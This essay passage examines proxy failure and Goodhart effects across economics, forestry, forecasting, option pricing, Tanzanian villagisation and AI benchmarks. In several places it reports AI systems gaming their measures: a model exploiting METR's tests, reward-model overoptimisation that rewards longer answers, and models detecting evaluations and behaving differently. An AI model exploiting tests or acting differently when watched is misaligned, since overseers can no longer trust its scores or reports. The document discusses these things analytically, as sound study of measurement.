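Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the scores and *r* measures how much the teacher dislikes an unpredictable income. The best bonus is smaller when the test is noisier. But even with a perfectly accurate test, the best bonus falls to zero once an hour of reasoning is worth 12.50 dollars. If it is worth 15 dollars, any bonus leaves the pupils worse off. A more accurate test doesn't solve this problem, because the problem comes from the task that nobody measures.

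In Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result, a builder can divide attention freely between finishing on time and doing careful work. If careless work makes the job worthless, the customer should pay a fixed price, because any bonus for finishing on time draws all the builder's attention to speed. The result requires that people do some work willingly without a bonus. Many earlier models assumed they don't, and a fixed wage makes little sense under that assumption.

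The formula also covers tasks that help each other. If an extra hour on basic skills made it easier to teach reasoning, *k* would be negative and the best bonus would exceed 10 dollars. A school could also avoid the problem by splitting the job, so that one teacher taught basic skills for a bonus while a colleague on a fixed salary taught reasoning.

There is some evidence that businesses behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on American electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff where each person's sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents elsewhere. They also note that in hamburger chains, the owner of a franchised restaurant keeps at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of an otherwise identical company-owned one typically gets no explicit bonus. The owner has a reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value,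 which is hard to measure, but a manager with a sales bonus might neglect it to raise this month's sales. These are correlations, and firms may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

Diverted effort fits the cases of the Chicago teachers who concentrated on pupils near the pass mark and the law school careers staff who traced graduates instead of advising students. It can't explain why American mathematics scores also rose on a national test that nobody drilled for.

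### What the objective leaves out

The teacher in the example still spends two hours on reasoning under the largest bonus, because each further change tires her more than the last. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a machine that keeps improving its score, with no fatigue to limit it. A person cares about several features of the world but can list only some of them in the machine's instructions. All the features draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

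One of their examples is a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they instruct the system to raise only the first two, which are easier to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent users' limited attention by requiring that the squares of the four quantities add up to no more than 100. The value to the designers is the sum of the four quantities. The table shows one path the system might take, with starting values chosen for easy arithmetic.

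| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score the system sees | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the designers benefit, because a site with so little revenue gains more from extra revenue than it loses in diversity. The true value peaks at 20 and then falls, but the score rises throughout, so anyone watching only the score would miss the decline.

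The first theorem in the paper explains why the unmeasured features end at zero, their lowest possible value in this example. If diversity were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free attention that could be used to raise revenue, so the system would not yet have reached its highest score. The theorem assumes that increasing any feature uses more of the shared resource, that the score rises with every measured feature, and that the system settles at the highest score it can reach.

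Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be terrible, and in the table the final value is only slightly below the starting one. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An unlisted feature must be able to fall very low, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the instructions or switches the machine off.

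Designers who can intervene while the system runs are in a much better position. In the example, they could stop it when all four quantities reach 5. They can also keep rewriting the list to contain the features that currently matter most relative to the resources those features use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome at each step if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system may waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

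*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this paper with others that propose limiting how hard a system pursues a flawed objective. It also describes instructing AI as closely related to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of paying an employee.

The German plantations fit this mechanism better than any other case. Light and soil were the shared resource. The foresters' list included timber but not underbrush, dead wood or fodder plants, and these became scarce. The process never ran to completion in the plantations, although it does in the theorem. If an unmeasured feature doesn't compete for anything, the model gives no reason for it to decline.

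An objective can also fail because it includes something it shouldn't. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching a goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn another. It passes through an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 points and each attempt takes about 1,000 steps, so an agent that keeps returning to the goal averages about one point a step. If the designer mistakenly gives 50 points for each step spent in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there forever and never reaches the goal.

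The error is small, since the designer has overvalued only one place, giving it a twentieth of the true reward. But the example is designed to make a small error harmful, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. Law school rankings once had a mild version of this problem, when they rewarded schools both for spending money and for the results the money was supposed to achieve.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

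A measure can also become more accurate by changing the thing it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the average outcome is 10 plus half the published forecast. A forecaster who begins with a forecast of 0 sees an outcome of 10 and publishes 10 next time. The outcome is then 15, and after that 17.5 and 18.75. Each update halves the remaining distance to 20, where the process settles, because

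$$10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 = 20$$

The forecast is now accurate on average, but only because publishing it changed the outcome, which was 10 when the forecast was 0. Someone who checked the forecaster's record would find nothing wrong. Not every forecast would become accurate this way. If the forecaster published 30, the outcome would be 25.

The updating settles down because the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. If it moved one and a half times as far, successive forecasts would be 0, 10, 25 and 47.5, and they would go on rising. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of a prediction program leads to a single stable result if

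$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the data shift when the program changes by one unit. The program learns by minimising a penalty for errors. The constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply this penalty curves around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the penalty's slope can change when the program or the data change. For the squared error of a simple forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ is below 1. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is one half. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

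When a forecast affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can have a smaller average error than a stable one, which matches the chance it produces. Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50 per cent, and that chance rises by a quarter of a point for every point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is about 63.3 per cent. A forecast of 70 per cent raises the true chance to 65, so it is wrong by five points, but the average squared error falls from 0.232 to 0.230 because the coin has become more predictable. Judging forecasters only by the size of their errors may therefore reward them for influencing the outcome.

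Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the requirement on the shape of the penalty, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) applies that requirement to the network's predictions instead of its parameters. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) find that retraining converges in a wider range of cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

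Using older data can steady a forecast that changes what it predicts. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast is high, so that traffic is 10 minus the forecast. If the first forecast is 0, a forecaster who uses only the latest traffic figure will alternate between 0 and 10 forever. One who averages the last two figures will publish 0, 10, 5, 2.5 and 6.25, and later forecasts will get closer to 5. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for measuring how uncertain such estimates are while the forecasts are still changing the data.

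The law school ranking resembles this model because it uses a reputation survey, but the magazine has changed its formula several times, so the process never had long to settle.

### Option prices

The best-documented case of a theory that made the world fit it better comes from finance. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of how to price such options, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) asks whether the theory described the exchange's prices or helped to produce them.

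The theory prices an option by finding a combination of simpler assets that pays the same. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 120 or 90 next month, and borrowing is free. An option to buy the share at 100 will pay either 20 dollars or nothing. A trader who buys two-thirds of a share and borrows 60 dollars will also end up with either 20 dollars or nothing. This combination costs 6.67 dollars, so the option should cost the same.

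Traders who believed the theory could profit by trading against prices that departed from it. If the option sold for 13.33 dollars, a trader could sell it, buy the matching combination and keep 6.67 dollars at no risk. As more traders did this, their sales would push the price down. MacKenzie uses this to reject the idea that any formula would have come true if enough important people had adopted it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled the price, people who followed their formula would have lost money to those who didn't.

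The theory also assumed a market without trading costs, in which anyone could borrow freely. No such market existed in 1973. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo conclude in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the theory succeeded because the market changed to resemble these assumptions more closely and because traders used the theory to exploit mispriced options, rather than because it described a pattern already present in the prices.

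MacKenzie cautions that prices might have moved towards the theory for other reasons, such as cheaper trading that would have come anyway. The fit is also hard to test, because the formula requires a figure for how much the share price will vary, which nobody can observe directly. Even an option's actual price can be unclear. In one case, options to buy Polaroid shares at 40 dollars traded at 3.25, 3.375 and 3.50 dollars while the share price stayed at 37.50.

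Brisset, a historian of economics who has re-examined the case, dates the close fit to between 1973 and 1987. In October 1987 the American stock market fell by more than a fifth in a day, and option prices have persistently departed from the original formula since. Some investors had been using the same theory to protect their portfolios by selling as prices fell, and these sales may have deepened the crash. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the term for cases in which people's use of a model undermines its assumptions.

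### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects covers some of the same ground. The regressional kind is the problem of luck in the score.

In the extremal kind, a selector pushes the proxy beyond the range where it tracks the goal. Height helps a basketball player, but the tallest people on record often had an illness that made it hard to walk, let alone play. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is harder to foresee than the regressional kind, because the change comes suddenly, with no sign of it in ordinary cases.

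The causal kind occurs when the proxy and the goal are linked but the proxy doesn't produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a program that learns to predict quality may come to reward length. A developer who trains a chatbot against this program will then get longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this would look much the same as the regressional kind in its own experiments, so scores alone may not be enough to tell the kinds apart.

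The adversarial kind requires someone trying to game the proxy, such as a teacher who alters answers. According to the 2022 paper, this was unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak, but the paper warned that its results might stop holding once models could do it. METR's later trouble with a model that exploited its tests suggests the warning was justified. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial kind further by how the regulator and the agent each behave.

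Some cases don't fit neatly under any of these headings. A teacher who shifts her effort towards the test may not want to deceive anyone, so "adversarial" is a harsh word for her. A forecast that becomes accurate by changing the outcome has no obvious place either, because the classification covers ways in which a proxy diverges from a goal.

### Whether proxy failure is inevitable

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that proxy failure is a risk in any system that pursues a goal, including brains and evolving species as well as organisations. The rats in the title come from Hanoi under French rule, where the authorities paid catchers for each rat tail they delivered. Live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed, and some people set up rat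 farms.

A summary from the University of Bonn (2023) describes the proposed principle as a pressure that pushes a measure away from its goal whenever someone relies on it. The pressure need not make the measure useless, and John and colleagues spend much of their article on what limits it. Competition is one such limit, because a firm that rewards its managers for a figure unrelated to profit may lose business to a firm that doesn't.

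The journal printed the article with commentaries. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024) agreed that proxy failure is a single phenomenon and applied the idea to measuring animals' well-being. Another commentary objected that words such as "goal" and "agent" mislead when applied to a brain chemical or a peacock, and that the article lacked a fully general account of what proxy failure is. A third disputed the opening example, arguing that counting dead rats was part of an exploitative colonial project and that the deeper problem is that no single standard can express an idea such as hygiene or justice. A commentary on universities argued that proxy failure there was worse than the article suggested, because different groups' proxies reinforce one another's failures.

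The objection about general terms is serious. A peacock's tail and a school's test results may both have become less reliable signs of what they once indicated, but only the test has someone, the head teacher, who can change it. The claim about pressure is also hard to refute, because a measure's failure can always be attributed to strong pressure and its survival to something that held the pressure back. The smaller models are more useful in practice because each depends on something an investigator can try to estimate, such as how much luck affects the score or how much time one task takes from another.

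None of these models includes the courts and police that made actual landholding match the registers. The window tax case needs little explanation beyond householders not wanting to pay. The table matches each case to the mechanism that explains most of it and marks where the fit is poor.

| Case | Closest mechanism | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Money targets in the 1970s | Luck in the score | Partial: people may also have reacted to the targets, and the oil shock disturbed the figures |
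| German forests | Omitted features | Good for fodder and dead wood; poor for the recent spruce losses, which owe more to unsuitable sites and drought |
| Window tax | Deliberate avoidance | Good, though householders became no poorer by it |
| Land registers | A record that changes its object | Poor: courts and police did the work |
| American test scores | Diverted effort | Good for pupils near the pass mark; poor for gains on the national mathematics test |
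| Emergency waiting times | Diverted effort | Good for ambulance queues; poor for the fall in deaths |
| Law school rankings | Forecasts that change the outcome, and diverted effort | Good for the reputation survey; partial elsewhere, because the formula kept changing |
| Chatbot Arena | Luck in the score | Good for identical variants; poor where the variants really differ |
| ImageNet | Luck in the score | Poor: the ranking hardly changed on new pictures |
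| SWE-bench | Omitted features | Partial: the tests ignore code quality, but many faults were plain errors in the tasks |
| AI safety tests | Deliberate gaming | Uncertain: recognising a test often has little effect on behaviour |
| Option pricing | Forecasts that change the outcome | Good from 1973 to 1987; poor afterwards |

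## Faulty scheme or faulty execution

Between 1973 and 1976 the government of Tanzania moved millions of farmers into planned villages, and the country needed large imports of food. The plan may have failed because it left out something the farmers needed, such as good soil within walking distance. Or the plan may have been reasonable, but officials carried it out too fast and by force. Critics of forest tables, school tests and AI benchmarks disagree in the same way. The distinction matters because a faulty scheme should be redesigned or dropped, while a badly executed one might work with more time, better staff or lower stakes.

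### Scott's four conditions

Scott thinks a full disaster requires four conditions. The first two are simplification, which gives officials the means to reorganise a society, and high modernism, which makes them want to. The other two are an authoritarian state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse. He thinks high modernism can even lead to useful reform where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens.

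The four conditions seem to put the blame on politics, but they explain only how officials can impose a bad plan on millions of people. To explain why the plan is bad, Scott argues that no formal scheme can run on its own rules alone, which puts the blame on the scheme. He writes that more time, more skill and a better "bedside manner" would not have saved the Tanzanian villages, because the government could never have gathered the local knowledge it needed.

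He accepts that central planning may be the best way to explore space, control floods or stop an epidemic.

The four conditions are hard to apply to Tanzania. Scott describes its state as relatively benign and weak, and its farmers resisted by escaping, smuggling and working slowly. Yet he counts its compulsory villages among the great human tragedies of the twentieth century, so the conditions must be matters of degree. *The Drama of Development* (Bähre and Lecocq, 2007) questions whether African states had much legibility either. Most had incomplete censuses and poor tax and land records, and were trying to create legibility and use it at the same time.

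Bähre and Lecocq also see a catch-22 in Scott's account. A plan that works as designed destroys the livelihoods it replaces, but once people adapt it to make it bearable, it is no longer working as designed. This makes it hard to say what would count as a success.

### Moving Tanzania into villages

At independence in 1961, about 11 million of the 12 million people in rural Tanzania lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, the first president, told parliament in 1962 that the country could not provide schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors unless people lived in villages. Under his policy of *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood", he also asked villagers to farm some land together. At first he insisted that officials persuade people rather than force them.

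Most people stayed where they were, and in December 1973 Nyerere made village living compulsory. The army and militia transported families in trucks, and officials had many houses burned so that the owners couldn't go back. Officials also told people that only those who moved peacefully would get famine relief.

Officials chose many of the sites by looking for blank spots on a map, preferably near a road. In a rehearsal in the Dodoma region in 1970, planning teams had one day for each village, and they had even less during the national campaign. About 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Some families whose crops depended on annual flooding had to move to poor soil on higher ground. Others now lived too far from their fields to guard the crops against pests. Crowding people and animals together also helped spread cholera and livestock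 diseases.

The campaign largely spared the rich coffee and tea districts around Kilimanjaro and west of Lake Victoria. People there already lived close together, and the state needed the income from their crops. Many senior officials also came from these districts.

Nobody knows exactly how many people moved. Scott's figure is at least 5 million. Nyerere reported that the number of people living in villages rose from 2,028,164 in 1973 to about 13,065,000 a few years later, and claimed that some 70 per cent of the population had moved house. He seems to have assumed that everyone newly counted in a village had moved there:

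$$13{,}065{,}000 - 2{,}028{,}164 \approx 11 \text{ million}$$

That would be about two-thirds of the population. But officials sometimes registered an existing settlement as a new village without moving anyone. *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal, 2012) found this in the south-eastern region of Mtwara. In 1969, Mtwara had 333 of the country's 476 official villages.

Officials had reason to inflate these totals because their careers depended on them. One recalled giving up a selective approach after another region reported that it had almost finished. A few truckloads of angry families beside surveyors' stakes counted as a village. Other officials cared about appearances and might have a house taken down and rebuilt fifty feet away to keep the row straight.

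### Food, clinics and schools

African Arguments' *Tanzania* cites the political theorist Mahmood Mamdani, who writes that the country exported 540,000 tons of maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974. By 1975, food production per person had fallen back to its 1960 level. Nyerere himself said the money spent on imported food would have bought a cow for every family.

Village officials had little influence over these numbers, but the numbers are still weak evidence about the villages. The country was already importing food in 1973, before the compulsory campaign began, and the rains were poor in 1973 and 1974. Trade figures also leave out any maize that farmers ate, smuggled or sold privately instead of selling to the state. The moves almost certainly reduced harvests, since they uprooted families and put many of them on worse land, but the national totals can't show by how much.

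Services improved over a longer period. The Transnational Institute's *Back to the Future*, an account sympathetic to Nyerere, reports that the country had only 12 fully qualified doctors at independence. By 1985 every town and a third of the villages had a dispensary. A typical village had about 1,700 people, so one clinic could serve many more families than it could have among scattered farms. But two-thirds of the villages still had none more than a decade after their residents had moved.

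Lal interviewed elderly people in three Mtwara villages in 2008. Some women said they felt safer after the move, because if a thief came, they could shout and everyone would help. Several people remembered officials promising services that never arrived, and one man said the government had brought only fertiliser, which the villagers didn't know how to use. By 2008, years of government spending cuts had made some of them nostalgic for Nyerere's time, so their memories are better evidence of how the villages differed than of whether life improved.

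Mamdani also credits the policy with a political success. Under indirect rule, the British had governed through chiefs and separate customary laws for each ethnic group. He considers *ujamaa* the most successful attempt by any former colony to dismantle that system. He is judging the whole project of building a nation, and it would be hard to say what the forced moves contributed.

### Schneider's objection

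The political scientist Leander Schneider, who has studied the Tanzanian archives, doubts that tidy plans and straight rows explain the failure. As Bähre and Lecocq summarise his 2007 article, he argues that the use of force caused resentment and that many villagers left, which undermined the project. He also objects to treating authoritarian rule as a background condition, because he thinks the power struggles behind it should be central to the explanation.

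Good Authority's review of Schneider's later book describes how Nyerere's views changed. He had imagined villages that governed themselves through farmers' free decisions. When few farmers moved, he called them stubborn and ignorant and concluded that they needed education and leadership. Schneider's Jacobin essay *How Socialism in the Villages Went Wrong* (2024) also presents Nyerere as trying to build socialism on village values instead of imposing it from above.

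The fate of the Ruvuma Development Association supports Schneider. Young members of the ruling party, TANU, started its first communal villages in 1960, and by the late 1960s there were fifteen. They had a school, a shared mill and a marketing association that neighbouring villages envied. Nyerere held up one of them as an example to the country. Then the government ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco. The villagers protested because they thought it was too much work for no profit. In 1968 TANU banned the association and seized its property, which a government interested mainly in productive, cooperative villages would not have done.

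Force also made the planners' ignorance more harmful. If enough families refuse to move to a dry hillside, even a planner who knows nothing about soil may learn to choose another site. By compelling people to move, the government lost the easiest way to get the local knowledge that Scott says it lacked. A voluntary programme might therefore have avoided many of the bad sites even with the same maps.

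### Lal's objection

Lal objects to Scott's remark that Tanzania revealed "something generic about the projects of the modern developmentalist state". In her view, this approach ignores what Tanzanians believed they were doing, treats their policy as a poor copy of a European one, and assumes that the state was a single actor. Lal lists Schneider among the writers who stress the state's arrogance, so Scott's two critics do not agree with each other.

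She traces how people used the idea of self-reliance, which drew on Mao's China, British colonial "self-help" schemes and local contempt for idleness. Some national officials used it to tell villagers not to expect much from the government. In Mtwara, local officials recruited people by promising clinics and water. Between 1967 and 1972, many families there moved only a short distance, into settlements of 10 to 100 households, and kept farming their old cashew plots. From 1973, party youths and militiamen forced people into villages of at least 250 households.

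These details show that the policy varied greatly from place to place, but varied results can still have a common cause. In 2005 Scott had answered a similar criticism from the anthropologist Tania Li. He compared local events to skirmishes, which look confusing up close but form larger patterns of change when seen from a distance. Bähre and Lecocq reply that the local events may themselves be the pattern.

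The Ethiopian case gives Scott some support. Ethiopia's military government began a national resettlement campaign in 1985 and claimed within about a year to have moved 4.6 million people into 4,500 villages. The government used a standard grid for villages of 1,000 people, and surveyors made one farmer move his house about 20 feet into line. The campaign was much more brutal than Tanzania's, and Scott blames it for much of the famine that followed, though there was also a drought. But Ethiopian officials had visited Tanzania to study its programme, so the two campaigns may be similar partly because Ethiopia copied Tanzania.

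### Hayek and the oil companies

The economist Bradford DeLong (1999) raises a different objection in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*. He argues that Scott's main point belongs to Friedrich Hayek, who made it decades earlier in his debate with socialist economists. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in pieces scattered across many people's minds, and that no planner can collect it. Scott cites Hayek several times, once with approval on the weakness of command economies. But DeLong complains that Scott makes no use of the essays closest to his own argument, and suspects that Scott feared looking like a free-market conservative. Myers (2025) applies Hayek's argument directly to Tanzania in *Hayek Against Ujamaa*.

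Scott had tried to distance himself from Hayek in his introduction. He wrote that his case against certain states was not a case for unrestrained markets, because large companies standardise the world as much as governments do. But he thought a company's simplifications, unlike a government's, have to be profitable.

DeLong calls this comparison "at best undemonstrated". He points out that companies that try to turn their workers into machines usually fail and lose their place to competitors who value skill. People buy tasteless tomatoes bred for machine picking because they are cheap. This is a good answer where customers have a choice, unlike the Tanzanian farmers, who could not refuse the village. It is weaker where the damage falls on people who aren't buying anything, such as the villagers who lost their firewood to a profitable spruce plantation.

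The anthropologist James Ferguson questioned the comparison on different grounds in his 2005 article "Seeing Like an Oil Company". He argued that companies in Africa often don't standardise a country at all. In Angola, for example, oil firms work mostly offshore and rely on private security, so they have little need to map the rest of the country, count its people or rearrange its farms. On his account, such a company does harm mainly by ignoring the population rather than by reorganising it, as Nyerere's government did.

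### Three tests

An investigator can separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a village normally harvests 100 tons of maize. The invented figures below show its harvest after the village moves, depending on who chose the new site and whether families could refuse to go.

| | Families forced to move | Families free to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Site chosen from a map | 60 | 80 |
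| Site with good soil | 85 | 100 |

The forced move to the bad site causes a loss of 40 tons. A better site would prevent 25 tons of that loss if the government still used force, but only 20 if it had already stopped. The site therefore accounts for 20 to 25 tons, depending on which change comes first. Scott's four conditions are an extreme case. If a disaster needs all four, removing any one would prevent the whole loss, so each accounts for all of it. It is then more useful to ask which condition would have been easiest to change.

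One test is to run the same scheme with less force or lower stakes. If it then works, the execution was at fault. Another is to repair the scheme and leave everything else unchanged. Investigators also need a measure of the outcome that doesn't come from the people who ran the scheme, since the official record may conceal a failure or understate a success.

The Ruvuma villages were the closest thing to a voluntary version of Nyerere's scheme, and they seem to have done better than most. But their founders were enthusiasts, and Scott notes that the villages received so much outside help that it is hard to tell whether they could have supported themselves. Cashew growing in Mtwara provides another comparison, since many families there kept their trees after the early moves but lost easy access to them after 1973. The national cashew harvest fell steeply in the following years, but low official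 prices and a mildew disease also contributed.

A British scheme of the late 1940s comes closer to testing a simplified plan without resistance from farmers. The colonial government and a subsidiary of Unilever set out to clear three million acres in what is now Tanzania and grow peanuts with machines, without involving African smallholders. When they gave up in 1950, they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown. Resistance from farmers can't explain this failure. The planners had used general figures for clearing land and spreading fertiliser, with no soil maps or field trials, and the clay soil set hard in the dry season. Haste made things worse, because the planners allowed only nine weeks to survey the land and did much of the survey from the air.

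Soviet collective farms grew wheat and other grains fairly successfully but did badly with fruit, vegetables and eggs, under the same government and the same coercion. Scott argues this is because wheat tolerates routine treatment, whereas raspberries need the right soil, yearly pruning and careful picking, and spoil within days. This suggests the scheme suited some crops and not others. But families grew most of the fruit and vegetables on small private plots, where they also had more reason to work hard.

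The tests give mixed results for forests, schools, hospitals and benchmarks.

| Case | Comparison | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago school exams | Before and after 1996, when results began to carry penalties | Cheating rose in weak classes | The stakes caused some of the harm |
| South Australian pine | The same single species with better care and seedlings | Later crops outgrew the first | Poor execution |
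| SWE-bench Pro | The same tasks with corrected instructions and grading | Engineers saved most tasks but discarded nearly all those with weak tests | Mostly careless construction |
| Texas reading scores | A national test with no consequences for schools | Gains were less than half as large | The failure was real, but its source is unclear |
| English four-hour target | Deaths, which the target did not cover | Deaths probably fell | A crude scheme can still do good |

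### The same dispute over AI in 2026

Governments and companies now have to decide how far to trust tests of AI systems. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, argues that the scheme is at fault. In its view, AI tests are part of the system they are supposed to judge, because developers compete on the results and train their models accordingly. Even a better benchmark would therefore soon stop being informative.

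They compare the problem with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until it was over. They add that AI models can adapt to a test without anyone instructing them to. But they overstate how quickly this happens by writing that models incorporate an evaluation's lessons while it is under way. A model's weights don't normally change during a test. The model may detect the test and behave differently, but a lasting adaptation requires further training, which the developer chooses to do. That makes the developer's conduct, and so the execution, more important than the essay suggests.

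Gasser and colleagues would keep measurement, but they want overseers to examine their own tests continually and to treat a failing test as evidence about the industry. Every major evaluation would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. Regulators would use several measures instead of a single score, and evaluators with different incentives would check one another. The essay also cites a March 2026 report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release are much less developed than methods for testing them before release.

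These are sensible proposals, but the essay's claim that decay is inevitable goes too far. After a decade of competition on ImageNet, programs tested on new pictures ranked in almost the same order as before. Better measurement also exposed the discrepancy in the Volkswagen case. Researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road, where the software didn't detect a test.

*There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 paper by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, including the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, argues that law has the opposite problem, because lawyers and courts know too little about the AI products they use. The paper calls a field legible if the public can find reliable test results for the products in common use. Legibility in Scott's sense lets officials understand a population, while here it would let customers and the public understand what companies sell, so the companies would have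 to give up some secrecy.

In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Ho reports more than 1,700 legal cases involving facts, precedents or laws invented by AI. This count can't show how often legal AI products make mistakes, because it leaves out unnoticed errors and the number of correct answers lawyers received.

The existing tests give conflicting answers. An academic study found that a research tool from the publisher Thomson Reuters gave false information in 33 per cent of its answers. The company replied that its own tests had found an error rate of 10 per cent. If each side had asked 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

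$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{200} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4 percentage points. A gap of 23 points is far too large to be chance, so the two sides must have asked different kinds of question or marked the answers differently. The company didn't publish its questions, so nobody outside can find out which. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised more than 94 per cent accuracy on a task so easy that a program which only counts words does nearly as well.

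Guha and colleagues don't think more tests will automatically help. They also cite Volkswagen, and note that a company can choose easy questions or publish only its best results. Most of their paper concerns who should run the tests. Vendors have money and expertise but want to look good. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but gain an advantage by keeping what they learn private. Academics are more independent but often can't access the products. Journals also usually expect them to publish their questions, which later models may train on. Public bodies have the right mandate but often lack the skills.

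The cost is also high, because lawyers have to mark many of the answers by hand. The right answer to a question about eviction can differ between counties and change when the law does. With enough money, the researchers would copy NIST's face recognition tests, in which a public agency compares companies' programs. If money were short, they would concentrate on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot for help.

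The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are looking at different stages. General-purpose models have had years of benchmarks that developers know well. Legal products have had very few, so a first independent test can reveal a great deal before any vendor has prepared for it. A legal benchmark's organisers could find out whether later tests would remain useful by publishing half the questions and keeping a comparable half secret from vendors, running the secret half themselves. If scores rose on the published half alone, vendors would be adapting to the questions. If they rose equally on both, the products would probably be getting better at that kind of question.
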